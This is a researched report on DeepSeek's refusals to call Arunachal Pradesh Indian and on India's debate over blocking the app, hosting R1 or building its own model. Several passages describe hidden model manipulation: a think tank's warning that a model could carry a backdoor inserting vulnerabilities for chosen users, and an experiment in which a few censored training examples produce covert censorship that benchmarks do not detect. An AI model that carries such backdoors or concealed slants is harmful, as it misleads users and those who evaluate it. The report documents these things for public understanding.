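# DeepSeek's Answers on Arunachal Pradesh and the Indian Response

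## What DeepSeek told Indian users about the border

In the last week of January 2025, Indians trying out DeepSeek, a free chatbot from the Chinese company of the same name, found that it would not confirm that Arunachal Pradesh is an Indian state. A screenshot of the refusal spread on X, and Indian newsrooms tested the app with their own questions over the next few days. The debate that followed was over whether India should block the app, run DeepSeek's published model on Indian servers (the IT minister's plan, announced on 30 January), or build its own model.

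### The disputed border

Arunachal Pradesh lies in India's far north-east, with Bhutan to its west, Myanmar to its east and Tibet to its north. India governs it as a state, while China claims it as southern Tibet and calls it Zangnan. In March 2024, India's foreign ministry reiterated that the state "was, is and will always be an integral and inalienable part of India", as quoted in NDTV's *China's DeepSeek Evades Questions On Arunachal Pradesh*. The United States also recognises it as Indian.

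Ladakh, near the other end of the Himalayas, is a union territory, meaning New Delhi governs it directly. China claims parts of it and holds Aksai Chin, a high plateau that India regards as eastern Ladakh. The two countries have never agreed on a boundary, and their troops face each other across the Line of Actual Control, an unmarked line between the territory each holds.

India and China fought a war over Aksai Chin and what is now Arunachal Pradesh in October and November 1962. Chinese troops advanced deep into Arunachal Pradesh and then withdrew, but China kept Aksai Chin. In 2020 their soldiers clashed in Ladakh, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. India responded partly by banning Chinese apps, with TikTok among the first. It had banned more than 300 by early 2025, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship.

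Relations have eased a little since. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Xi Jinping met in August 2025 and reaffirmed their interest in settling the border (Ganguly, 2026, *China-India Brief*). It was still unsettled in August 2026, when India's foreign ministry called the issue "most serious" amid unconfirmed reports of Chinese troop movements in Arunachal Pradesh, according to The Week's *Amid reports of Chinese troop activity in Arunachal, India warns Beijing* (2026).

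### The app and the model

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company's previous model, V3, had come out in December, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at only $5.6 million. NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's policy think tank, compared the effect on the industry to that of Sputnik. By 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store.

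Much of the Indian argument depends on distinguishing the DeepSeek app from the R1 model. The app is a chatbot that the company runs on the web and on phones, with user data stored in China. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own machines. When the app refuses a question, the cause may be a trained-in bias, which is in the parameters and therefore in every downloaded copy. It may also be an app-level filter, a separate check that runs only on DeepSeek's servers and blocks the question or deletes the answer.

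Outlook Business' *Xi Jinping, Tiananmen Square, Indo-China War* gave Indian readers roughly this account at the time, describing a model with content policies trained into it and a keyword filter added as a second safeguard. Anyone else who runs R1 can leave the filter out. Abhivardhan, who chairs the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, pointed the magazine to Perplexity, an American search company already running R1 on US servers without the filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 as a case study of the same distinction between training and filtering, and warns against treating its censorship as a superficial layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model.

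DeepSeek has a legal reason to use both training and external filters. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require public chatbots to "uphold the core socialist values" and forbid content that may harm national security. Developers must also pass a security assessment and obtain approval before launch, according to Phayul, a Tibetan exile news site. A chatbot that calls Arunachal Pradesh Indian is therefore a legal risk for its maker in China, even if the person asking is in Guwahati. Training alone is unreliable because a model's output varies from one run to the next and users can often persuade it to answer questions it has refused. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) argues that Chinese companies add external filters for this reason.

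### What the newsrooms asked

The post that started the row showed two prompts, a statement that Arunachal Pradesh is an Indian state and a request to name the north-eastern states. DeepSeek gave both the same reply, labelled the stock refusal in the table below: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The news site News18 repeated both prompts and got the same result, according to the Mokokchung Times, a newspaper in the north-eastern state of Nagaland.

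On 28 January, Republic World's *'Let's Talk About Something Else' Says DeepSeek R1 on Arunachal Pradesh Query* (2025) compared DeepSeek with three competitors. Asked where Arunachal Pradesh is, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all placed it in north-eastern India and described its borders, landscape or history. OrissaPOST, a newspaper in the eastern state of Odisha, ran a more alarming headline the same day, *'Ladakh integral part of China', says DeepSeek* (2025).

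Three more tests followed on 29 January. The Telegraph Online's *Does DeepSeek answer questions on Arunachal Pradesh?* (2025) checked a politician's claim that the app did answer such questions. BorderLens' *China’s DeepSeek AI* (2025) covered the widest stretch of the border, including Tawang, a district of Arunachal Pradesh, and Doklam, a plateau claimed by both China and Bhutan, where Indian and Chinese troops faced off in 2017. Asianet Newsable's *'Beyond my current scope'* (2025) recorded its test on video and asked about Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government who comes from Arunachal Pradesh.

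NDTV then ran its own test, *1962 Indo-Sino War, Arunachal Pradesh*. It was out by 30 January, when Cobrapost's article of the same title (2025) summarised it. In the table, prompts in quotation marks are worded as the outlet printed them. The others are paraphrases because the outlet gave no exact wording.

| Outlet | Date (2025) | Question | What the app returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X post, via NDTV | Week of 27 January | "Arunachal Pradesh is an Indian state" | Stock refusal |
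| X post, via NDTV | Week of 27 January | "name the northeastern states of India" | Stock refusal |
| News18, via Mokokchung Times | Not given | Each north-eastern state in turn | Answers on all except Nagaland, which drew the stock refusal |
| Republic World | 28 January | "Where is Arunachal Pradesh?" | Stock refusal |
| OrissaPOST | 28 January | Whether Ladakh is part of China | "Ladakh is an integral part of China's territory", with a warning against separatism |
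| OrissaPOST | 28 January | Whether Ladakh belongs to India or China | India administers it; China "resolutely safeguards" its territorial integrity |
| OrissaPOST | 28 January | Whether Aksai Chin and Arunachal Pradesh are part of India | Stock refusal |
| The Telegraph Online | 29 January | "Is Arunachal Pradesh a part of India" | Stock refusal |
| The Telegraph Online | 29 January | "Arunachal Pradesh jurisdiction" | Stock refusal |
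| Asianet Newsable | 29 January | Its views on the border dispute in Arunachal Pradesh and Ladakh | Stock refusal |
| Asianet Newsable | 29 January | "Where is Arunachal Pradesh?" | Stock refusal |
| Asianet Newsable | 29 January | "Which state does India's minorities affairs minister Kiren Rijiju belong to?" | Stock refusal |
| Asianet Newsable | 29 January | "Who is Kiren Rijiju?" | A short biography, which vanished as it reached his home state |
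| BorderLens | 29 January | Whether Arunachal Pradesh is part of India; about Aksai Chin; why China renames places in Arunachal Pradesh | Stock refusal each time |
| BorderLens | 29 January | About Tawang | "Server is busy. Please try again later." |
| BorderLens | 29 January | About the Doklam standoff | Doklam is "part of China's inherent territory" |
| NDTV | By 30 January | "Summarise the Indo-Sino War", and why it happened | Deflected |
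| NDTV | By 30 January | Whether Arunachal Pradesh is an Indian state | Stock refusal |
| NDTV | By 30 January | About Aksai Chin | Stock refusal |

### Signs of a filter

The most informative rows are the ones with routine questions. "Where is Arunachal Pradesh?" is basic geography, and a request for a list of north-eastern states doesn't call for an opinion about China. A system that looks for certain names and topics would refuse both, whereas one that weighed what the user wanted would have little reason to. In *Regarding DeepSeek AI Technology*, a speech to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament, Gowaal Padavi described something close to a controlled comparison. He said the app gave a detailed yes when asked whether Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh were each part of India, but gave the stock refusal when asked the same question about Arunachal Pradesh.

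The Rijiju answer is stronger evidence. Asianet's video shows the text listing his party and ministries and reaching "his home state of" before the whole message disappears. A language model produces its answer a fragment at a time and cannot retract text already on the user's screen, so something outside the model must have removed it. Users elsewhere saw the same thing happen with other subjects. Fortune (2025) described the app typing out an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, deleting it, and replacing it with the same sentence Indians were getting about Arunachal Pradesh. This shared wording links the immediate refusals to the deletions.

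DeepSeek also has a second refusal message, which seems to have a different source. When Asianet asked about Tiananmen Square, the reply began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". *R1dacted* (2025) records the same wording from R1 when run outside the app. None of the Indian border questions in the table produced this message.

The best technical evidence dates from six weeks later, when Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbots between 9 and 16 March 2025. They asked each chatbot 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated each version five times, and read the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Questions blocked before the model had written anything were blocked on all five tries. Blocks that came while the answer was arriving were much less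 consistent. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions blocked at that stage were blocked every time. DeepSeek reliably blocked "Who is the leader of China?" at that stage because the answer contains Xi Jinping's name. The Rijiju deletion looks like the same mechanism acting on a different name.

In earlier checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the first kind of block was just as consistent, so DeepSeek need not have built anything special for India. However, the March tests used V3 with web search on, which may not be the setup Indian users had in January.

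A simple list of banned words does not explain all the results. When News18 asked about the north-eastern states one at a time, DeepSeek answered on Arunachal Pradesh but not on Nagaland. A description of Nagaland would normally list Arunachal Pradesh as a neighbour, and the check on outgoing text may have caught the name there and missed it in other answers. But Assam also borders Arunachal Pradesh, and the answer on Assam went through. The filter was erratic in the March tests, so a single odd result may mean very little.

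The "server is busy" reply to a question about Tawang is even weaker evidence, because it may have been true. DeepSeek had outages that week under heavy traffic and a cyberattack.

Ablove and colleagues found that when DeepSeek blocks a question at the start, the screen shows no warning or label. Only the network traffic distinguishes the block from a refusal by the model, so a screenshot of an immediate refusal cannot establish which one occurred. A filter almost certainly removed the deleted answer, and it is also the most likely explanation for the immediate refusals, given their shared wording and the harmless questions.

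### Refusals and claims

Indian coverage often failed to distinguish between DeepSeek declining to say whose territory a place is and DeepSeek saying that it is China's. In these tests, the only clear case of DeepSeek assigning territory on the Indian border to China was its answer to OrissaPOST about Ladakh. The answer changed when OrissaPOST asked whether Ladakh belonged to India or to China. That reply began by calling Ladakh "a region administered by India as a union territory" before turning to the Communist Party's determination to defend Chinese territory. OrissaPOST's first question had included China's claim, which may have influenced the first answer.

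DeepSeek's answer on Doklam states a Chinese claim against Bhutan, not India. The China Media Project wrote that the Chinese version of DeepSeek calls any border region claimed by both India and China an integral part of China, but it published no transcript. Its comparison used copies of the models on third-party platforms, so the remark probably describes the model more than the app.

Such answers were common on Taiwan and Tibet. NDTV and Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* each report one on Taiwan and one on Tibet, as does Li (2025) in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, a test for the German broadcaster DW. Newsreel Asia's *DeepSeek Claims to Represent the Chinese Government* (2025) has one on Taiwan and one on the Dalai Lama, whom the chatbot accused of separatism. BorderLens, Phayul and Padavi each add one on Tibet. Counting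 each outlet or speaker once per subject, there are four cases on Taiwan and seven on Tibet, compared with one on land that India holds.

Several of these answers use "we". When Newsreel Asia asked who "we" referred to, DeepSeek replied, "I am speaking on behalf of the Chinese government", and also named the Communist Party. The reply is poor evidence that the government directed the answers, since a model trained on official prose will continue in the official voice when asked to explain itself. It does suggest that some of the phrasing came from official prose.

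The border count may be low only because the filter blocked some questions before the model could answer. Nobody can see what the model would have written in those cases, and the few available examples differ. Li's English questions about Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang produced long and fairly balanced answers, but the filter removed several within about two seconds, suppressing text that Beijing would have disliked. In Chinese, the replies were mostly slogans or refusals. The missing end of the Rijiju biography would probably have displeased Beijing too, since it was about to name Arunachal Pradesh as the home state of an Indian minister. The Ladakh answer, which the filter did not block, stated China's claim outright. An Indian reader therefore cannot assume that the stock refusal means "it belongs to China".

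### Meenakshi Lekhi's screenshot

On 29 January Meenakshi Lekhi, a politician from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and former junior foreign minister, posted a DeepSeek answer that contradicted all the others. "Arunachal Pradesh is an integral and inalienable part of the Republic of India," it read, adding that China had no right to claim another sovereign state's territory. Lekhi was "very pleased" with the answer and took it as a sign that the model had learned from Indian data. The Telegraph Online tried two prompts of its own the same day and got the stock refusal both times.

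Lekhi did not say what the prompt was, so it is unclear why the answer used the Indian foreign ministry's phrase "integral and inalienable part". The model could have produced it because Indian government statements were in its training data, as Lekhi supposed, or because the user had asked it to set out India's position.

The screenshot also carried the label "MrDeepSeek-R1", which does not identify the service that produced the text. Since anyone could run R1, and Perplexity already did, the answer may well have come from a copy without a filter. It could equally have come from DeepSeek's own app, if the filter missed it or someone captured it before it disappeared. If it was R1 running elsewhere, Lekhi had inadvertently provided a strong argument for hosting the model in India.

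### How far the evidence goes

The other screenshots share some of these weaknesses. Most outlets asked each question once. The app used both V3 and R1, and the reports seldom make clear which one answered. All the prompts that the Indian outlets printed are in English, though the language of a question could change the answer. When Radio Free Asia asked who owns the Liancourt Rocks, islets that South Korea and Japan both claim, the app called them disputed when asked in English and Korean territory when asked in Korean. A question about Tawang in Hindi might have produced a different answer.

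DeepSeek's answers also varied with the wording and timing of the question. When Radio Free Asia asked in English whether Taiwan was part of China, DeepSeek gave a full statement of Beijing's view. *Echoes of Power*, a March 2025 comparison of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, reports that DeepSeek responded to nearly the same question only by suggesting a change of subject, as it did to 11 others.

The refusal over Arunachal Pradesh is well documented despite these doubts. Seven newsrooms got it independently within a few days, using differently worded questions, and one recorded it on video. The Ladakh claim rests on one newspaper's screenshot of one reply, and no other outlet in the table reproduced it. It is too late to try reproducing it now. Ablove and colleagues noted that all five services they studied had changed since January 2025, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models behind the app,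 most recently with V4 in April 2026.

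## Block it, host it or build an Indian one

Gowaal Padavi, who represents Nandurbar in Maharashtra for the Congress, the main opposition party, described the refusal to the Lok Sabha on 11 March 2025, six weeks after the newsroom tests. He spoke in Zero Hour, a slot for urgent matters in which ministers need not reply. The date comes from a news agency report carried by NewsDrum, but Deccan Herald put the speech on Monday 10 March. By then the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised to host DeepSeek's model in India and invited bids to build an Indian one.

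### Blocking the app

For Padavi, the harm was the answer itself. India's Constitution recognises Arunachal Pradesh as a state, yet the app would not. He called that "shocking, disturbing, and lack of respect to India" and said it had hurt the sentiments of crores of Indians (a crore is ten million). He also complained that DeepSeek would not accept that Chinese troops had entered Indian territory. He wanted the app banned and taken down, and he wanted the foreign ministry to issue a notice to China. (The transcript has "the Republic of China", which is Taiwan's official name.)

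There is a reasonable argument for a diplomatic notice about a chatbot, though Padavi did not spell it out. Chinese law makes DeepSeek responsible for what its chatbot says about territory, so the Chinese government is better placed than the company to change the answer.

Padavi also used the speech to attack Prime Minister Modi, who once boasted of having a 56-inch chest. He challenged the government to show that its leader's chest did not measure 5.6 inches. He wanted more than a ban, and ended by saying that India should develop its own technology and use neither American nor Chinese technology.

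The security argument is different. *Security Concerns due to China's DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Model*, from the United Service Institution of India, a defence think tank in New Delhi, does not mention Arunachal Pradesh. Much of its case is about data. DeepSeek may store users' keystroke patterns, IP addresses and personal details in China, and Feroot, a Canadian security company, found code in the web login page linked to China Mobile, a state-owned operator. Another security company, Wiz, found unsecured DeepSeek databases holding over a million log entries, including chat histories.

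The think tank also worries that a chatbot that censors on the Communist Party's behalf can shape what its foreign users believe. It gives the example of kimchi, which DeepSeek wrongly described as Chinese when asked in Chinese. It also warns that a model could have a hidden backdoor, behaving normally until a particular organisation uses it and then introducing vulnerabilities.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that it keeps user data in China. USI of India gives no example of a backdoor and describes the risk as "undetected". But the backdoor claim matters most to anyone thinking of hosting the model, because a backdoor would be in the parameters they download.

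The think tank stops short of asking for a ban. It lists restrictions in Australia, Italy, Taiwan and South Korea and adds that India's finance ministry "has also banned the use of DeepSeek", which overstates what happened. The ministry told its staff not to use AI tools for official work and named ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek, according to The Morung Express' *Finance Ministry urges employees to avoid using ChatGPT, DeepSeek for official work*. A petition in the Delhi High Court did ask for a block. It combined the two lines of argument, alleging harm both to privacy and to India's sovereignty and integrity, as Jha reported in *How is government going to tackle DeepSeek AI?*

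### Hosting the model

Vaishnaw made two statements about DeepSeek that week, and some reports merged them. On Tuesday 28 January, at an event in Odisha, he praised its low cost, "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model", which he attributed to "the use of brain" (NDTV, *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison*). He was answering people who questioned how much India was spending on the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. He also seemed to have in mind Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said on a visit to India that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with his company at training such models. So the praise was an argument that India could afford to build its own model. Republic World's *Really Powerful Model* (2025) combined the praise with the hosting promise under Thursday's date, which made it look like a reason for hosting.

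Vaishnaw made the promise on 30 January, at a briefing on the IndiaAI Mission. He said DeepSeek was open source and "we are very soon going to host DeepSeek on Indian servers", as India had done with Meta's Llama model. Anything open source could be hosted the same way, he said, "so data privacy parameters can be addressed". His team had already worked out how many servers DeepSeek would need, according to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025). In another agency's account, published in The Morung Express as *Indian servers to host China's DeepSeek AI, address privacy concerns*, he named the concern more precisely as "cross-border data transfer".

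The Times of India reported that another purpose of hosting the model was to let the government check it for security. Officials said the testers would include CERT-In, India's cyber-security agency. The story appears in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a daily digest from the defence ministry's research organisation.

Neither Telangana Today nor the Times of India reports Vaishnaw saying anything about Arunachal Pradesh or the chatbot's answers. *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns* (Singh, 2025) doesn't either, though it mentions compliance with Indian regulations as a further benefit of hosting. The plan was a response to worries about data, and only its timing connects it to the border row.

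Taiwan News misunderstood it in another way, reporting that India was demanding that DeepSeek keep its search results on Indian servers. Vaishnaw had demanded nothing of DeepSeek, and he didn't need to, since anyone could download R1.

Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the ride-hailing company Ola and the AI company Krutrim, put the case for hosting most clearly. In February he wrote that Indians "should be cautious with the DeepSeek app" but could use the open model, "if securely deployed on Indian servers", to leapfrog in AI. The distinction is sound, because distrusting a company that collects your messages is no reason to refuse a model it has published. Aggarwal also had a commercial interest in hosting. Krutrim had just put R1 on its own servers and was charging ₹1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the rest of the month, according to Outlook Business' *India Can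 Use DeepSeek Model to Leapfrog AI Progress*.

### Building an Indian model

At the same briefing on 30 January, Vaishnaw invited proposals for Indian foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. IndiaAI, the body running the programme, asked for models that were trained on Indian datasets, suited India's context, languages and culture, and had biases removed from their data. It eventually received 506 proposals. Vaishnaw thought at least six developers could finish a model within eight to ten months, and perhaps within four to six. The government would provide access to 18,693 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and pay 40% of the cost, bringing the price below a dollar an hour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India plans foundational AI model*. Vaishnaw pointed out that DeepSeek had needed only about 2,000 GPUs.

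Indian researchers also saw DeepSeek as evidence that this could be done. "India could do a Mangalyaan in AI," said Gautam Shroff, a professor at IIIT-Delhi, referring to the Mars orbiter that India built for a fraction of what other countries had spent. Shroff thought Indian companies lacked "the capacity or even the desire" to build foundation models, which is an argument for public money. Pushpak Bhattacharya of IIT Bombay wanted models that would let farmers upload a photo of a diseased crop and get advice in their own language. Both spoke to the Indian Express, whose article is in the 30 January issue of DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025). Neither argument depends on how DeepSeek answers questions about the border.

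On 18 March, at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in New Delhi, Vaishnaw also argued that India needed its own language model because technology that is open today may not stay open. He gave OpenAI as an example and joked that it should perhaps change its name, according to Rediff Money's *IndiaAI Mission, Parliament Pact for Local AI Tech* (2025).

This doesn't apply to R1, since DeepSeek cannot take back a copy already on an Indian server. But models go out of date quickly, and a host who wants the next one needs DeepSeek to keep publishing its models. Vaishnaw's March argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on his January plan for long.

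In April he gave two reasons for wanting an Indian model, technological sovereignty and the elimination of cultural bias, according to Storyboard18's *Not late, just starting strong* (2025). The second reason and his January remarks about biased datasets are the closest he came to raising the complaint about Arunachal Pradesh, but they are not very close, since he could have said the same about an American model.

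### Which harm comes first

The three proposals are compatible. Padavi wanted a ban and an Indian model, Vaishnaw announced hosting and an Indian model on the same day, and a government could block the app while running R1 on its own servers. Supporters of the proposals disagree about which harm matters most, and each proposal addresses some harms much better than others.

| Harm | Block the app | Host R1 in India | Build an Indian model |
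|---|---|---|---|
| Users' data goes to China | Stops it, except for people who get round the block | Stops it only for people who give up the app | Stops it only for people who give up the app |
| The chatbot will not say that Arunachal Pradesh is Indian | Hides the answer without correcting it | Removes the app-level filter but keeps any trained-in bias | Lets Indian developers decide how to train the model |
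| India depends on a foreign supplier | Removes one supplier and leaves the American ones | Secures this model but not its successors | Ends dependence for the model but not for the chips |

Vaishnaw promised more data protection than local hosting can provide. A copy of R1 in an Indian data centre does not protect people who keep using DeepSeek's app, which was free, famous and already on people's phones. Only a block would stop their data going to DeepSeek, and he did not propose one. Advocates of blocking only DeepSeek have to argue that Indian data is in more danger in China than in the United States, because ChatGPT is foreign too and the finance ministry's advice treated the two apps alike. USI of India argues this, citing the founders' alleged closeness to the Communist Party.

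If the harm is what the chatbot says, the server's location doesn't matter. Padavi would presumably have rejected an Indian-hosted R1 anyway, because it is Chinese technology. Lingua Sinica, a publication of the China Media Project, was sceptical because the model's censorship and pro-Beijing training data could survive the move to an Indian server. However, hosting would solve the problem if the app's filter was the only cause, though Vaishnaw never offered hosting for that purpose. Whether the filter was the only cause depends on what R1 says about the border without it.

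Building an Indian model is the only proposal that offers a lasting answer to dependence, though a partial one. More than 14,000 of the GPUs that Vaishnaw announced were Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to CIO Tech Outlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power*. Vaishnaw was confident that Nvidia would keep supplying India, which he called "a trusted country", despite American export restrictions. USI of India was less sure and warned that a trade dispute with President Trump could set back India's chipmaking ambitions. At the Raisina Dialogue, Vaishnaw said a reasonably good Indian GPU was three to five years away. Until then, an Indian model would end the country's reliance on DeepSeek, which gives its product away, but would still need Nvidia chips, whose export Washington can restrict.

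### The size of the backlash

"There is nothing alarming as of now," a senior official told the Economic Times in a story that DRDO also reprinted. The official added that if India found a problem with data transfers, it would act "as we did in the past," a reference to the app bans of 2020. The threat of a block concerned data rather than DeepSeek's answers on Arunachal Pradesh.

There is no sign that the foreign ministry protested. When its spokesperson, Randhir Jaiswal, was asked about DeepSeek at a Friday briefing, apparently on 31 January, he talked about technology ties with Taiwan, according to Taiwan News. On 11 April, a month after Padavi's speech, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was asked whether India would ban the app. He said he would be "deeply evasive" and that he did not think there was "any determination" yet, according to ANI's *I don't think there is any determination*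 (2025).

The ministry can be much blunter about Arunachal Pradesh. ANI's *Arunachal Pradesh will remain an integral part of India* (2025) reports that when a woman from the state was detained at Shanghai airport in late 2025, India issued a démarche (a formal diplomatic protest) and made it public.

As the row began, DeepSeek's app rose from 102nd place on Apple's Indian store on 25 January to first on 27 January. It was still first the next day, when ChatGPT was eighth. Most Indian phones run Android, though, and there DeepSeek ranked only 193rd overall and 15th among productivity apps on 28 January, according to Das Gupta (2025), in *Disruptive China's AI DeepSeek most downloaded app on Apple iOS in India*. These rankings are too early to show whether the row affected downloads.

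More useful figures, published the following week, show that India accounted for 15.6% of all downloads since the app's launch, more than any other country (The Star, *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*, 2025). India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so this share indicates neither unusual enthusiasm nor a boycott. Some of those users had probably installed the app just to ask it about Arunachal Pradesh.

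## Whether running the model in India changes its answers

Hosting R1 in India keeps users' conversations away from DeepSeek, but the effect on the model's answers is harder to predict. A filter on DeepSeek's servers probably produced most of the refusals that Indian newsrooms recorded, so those refusals are weak evidence of how the model would answer without the filter.

### What hosting removes and what it keeps

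When a company downloads R1 and runs it on its own machines, users' questions never reach DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek can't collect them. This setup also lacks the app's filter, so nothing checks the questions or answers unless the company adds its own filter.

Running the model in India doesn't change its parameters, so any trained-in bias remains. A host can work against the bias by giving the model standing instructions or by training it further. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it had suppressed, and others that edited the parameters most associated with censorship. Both methods preserved most of the model's ability. But a company can host R1 without doing any of this extra work.

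### Krutrim and Yotta

Krutrim acted first. On 31 January 2025, the day after Vaishnaw promised to host DeepSeek, Bhavish Aggarwal announced that Krutrim's cloud had "DeepSeek models live, hosted on Indian servers", according to Business Today's *'India can’t be left behind...'* (2025). He did not say which models.

The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, followed on 11 February. Aryan reported in *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim brings DeepSeek R1 to Indian developers* that it ran on Nvidia H100 chips in India. The February price of ₹1 per million tokens was clearly promotional, since Krutrim charged about ₹16.60 for as much text from a Llama model about an eightieth the size.

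Yotta Data Services, a data-centre company, launched a free public chatbot called myShakti on 4 February. Yotta (2025) said that it had built the chatbot in four days and ran it on 128 H100 GPUs in its own data centre. It called myShakti India's first "fully sovereign" consumer chatbot, but this meant only that the servers were in India. Indian policy uses "sovereign" for models built in the country.

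Three days later, Yotta added that it stored users' IDs, prompts and results in India under its own control, so users had to trust Yotta rather than DeepSeek with their conversations. The company also promised "raw, unfiltered responses directly from the model", which would include any slant that DeepSeek had trained into it.

### The China Media Project's test

Alex Colville of the China Media Project compared both services with DeepSeek's original models. Krutrim and Yotta used slightly different versions, so Colville ran the original of each on a third-party platform, away from DeepSeek's servers, as a control. Colville asked each question twice because answers vary. If an Indian copy differs consistently from its control, the Indian company probably caused the difference. If they match, the answer probably comes from the model.

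| Subject | Original models (control) | myShakti | R1 on Krutrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights in Xinjiang | Same as myShakti | A record of "significant achievement and progress" | Detailed answers on sensitive Chinese subjects generally |
| Taiwanese who do not want to join China | Same as myShakti | Entitled to their opinion, but "compatriots" on both sides want national rejuvenation | Detailed answers on sensitive Chinese subjects generally |
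| Narendra Modi | Detailed answers | Listed criticisms in full, including an "authoritarian" style | Refused, even when asked who he is |
| India's fall in the press freedom index | Critical answer | Not reported | Refused |
| The Indian border | Any region that both countries claim is an integral part of China | Demchok is sometimes Chinese "since ancient times" and sometimes part of Ladakh | Both countries dispute and jointly occupy such regions |

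Colville concluded that Yotta had not retrained the model. When asked "press freedom index decline?" with no country named, myShakti answered about China. Colville also found that myShakti ran a smaller model than R1, which Yotta had not mentioned in its launch announcement. Yotta probably chose the smaller model to save money, since 128 H100s are more than enough to run the full R1.

The result for Demchok, a disputed sector of the border in Ladakh, is the most awkward for supporters of hosting the model in India. Colville asked about it several times, and at least once a chatbot marketed as sovereign and run on Indian servers said that land India claims had belonged to China since ancient times. An Indian user might well prefer DeepSeek's refusal over that answer.

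Krutrim's answer was better, and Colville called it "far closer to the truth", but it still differs from India's position that Arunachal Pradesh is Indian. The foreign ministry does not accept that the state is in dispute, and India governs it, so "jointly occupied" would be a poor description of it.

Colville reported no answer about Arunachal Pradesh itself from either service, and no other outlet seems to have published one. The closest is a partial answer from DeepSeek's own app. When Candid.Technology asked it, "Does China claim the territory of Arunachal Pradesh?", the app began a long explanation of the one-China policy, then removed it and gave the stock refusal.

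The deleted text presumably came from the model, which suggests that an unfiltered copy would include Beijing's position. This evidence is weak, because an answer to a question about China's claim is likely to describe that claim. Meenakshi Lekhi's screenshot, which may have come from a copy outside the app, suggests that an unfiltered copy would not include Beijing's position.

### Restrictions added in India

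Krutrim's version of R1 answered questions about Modi with its own stock sentence, "I'm sorry, but I do not have a fully formed response." It refused to say who the prime minister is, much as the DeepSeek app refused to say where Arunachal Pradesh is. Both refusals look more like the result of a filter triggered by a name than a response the model generated to the question.

Krutrim probably didn't need to take advantage of DeepSeek's "censorship architecture", as Colville suggested it had, because its own chatbot was already avoiding sensitive questions in much the same way. On 30 January, before Krutrim announced any DeepSeek model, Bose (2025), in *Everyone’s asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI*, put three questions to that chatbot for The Telegraph Online. It said its knowledge was "limited on this topic" when asked why India had slipped in the press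 freedom index under Modi, and again when asked which criminal charges Amit Shah, the home minister, had been cleared of. When asked why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire, it recommended Ola's website.

Candid.Technology also got no response about Shah's charges or Modi and the Gujarat riots. But Colville found that Krutrim V2, which the company built itself, gave critical answers about press freedom. The results may differ because Bose's question named Modi and Colville's may not have, or because Colville may have used the model without the chatbot's filter. Either explanation would suggest that the restriction was in the service, not in the model's parameters.

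An operator could train refusals into a model with little data. *R1dacted* describes an experiment in which researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in maths and science hardly changed, so a buyer looking only at benchmark scores would not notice the censorship. The censorship also spread to other topics related to China, and nothing about the method is specific to Taiwan.

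Colville attributes Krutrim's caution to an advisory that MeitY issued in March 2024. It required AI developers to ensure that their systems were free of bias and discrimination and did not undermine elections. The advisory also pointed developers to India's IT Rules of 2021, which ban content that threatens the country's unity, integrity or sovereignty, as well as "patently false" information meant to mislead or harass. Amnesty International has called those rules "draconian" because they let the government decide what is false.

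After complaints from the industry, the ministry said the advisory applied to large platforms, not to startups. Colville inferred that it probably covered Krutrim, as part of the Ola group, but probably not Yotta.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Krutrim was founded only in April 2023. It is younger than Yotta, whose chairman runs the Hiranandani Group, so it isn't obvious which of them counts as the startup. None of the rules Colville quotes requires a chatbot to hide who the prime minister is. The answer about scooters protected Ola rather than the government, which suggests that ordinary corporate caution explains at least some of the refusals.

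The IT Rules are more relevant to answers about the border. Under them, an Indian host whose chatbot calls Demchok Chinese could be accused of threatening India's integrity, much as DeepSeek would be at risk in China for calling Arunachal Pradesh Indian. Hosting the model in India therefore gives the operator a legal reason to add a filter that favors India's claims instead of China's.

### What is in R1's parameters

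*R1dacted* has the most detailed evidence on how R1 behaves outside DeepSeek's app. The researchers listed 96 sensitive subjects, using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and an OpenAI model. They removed questions that other companies' models flagged as harmful and kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of these and refused outright to answer the other 2.7%. In both cases it omitted its usual written reasoning.

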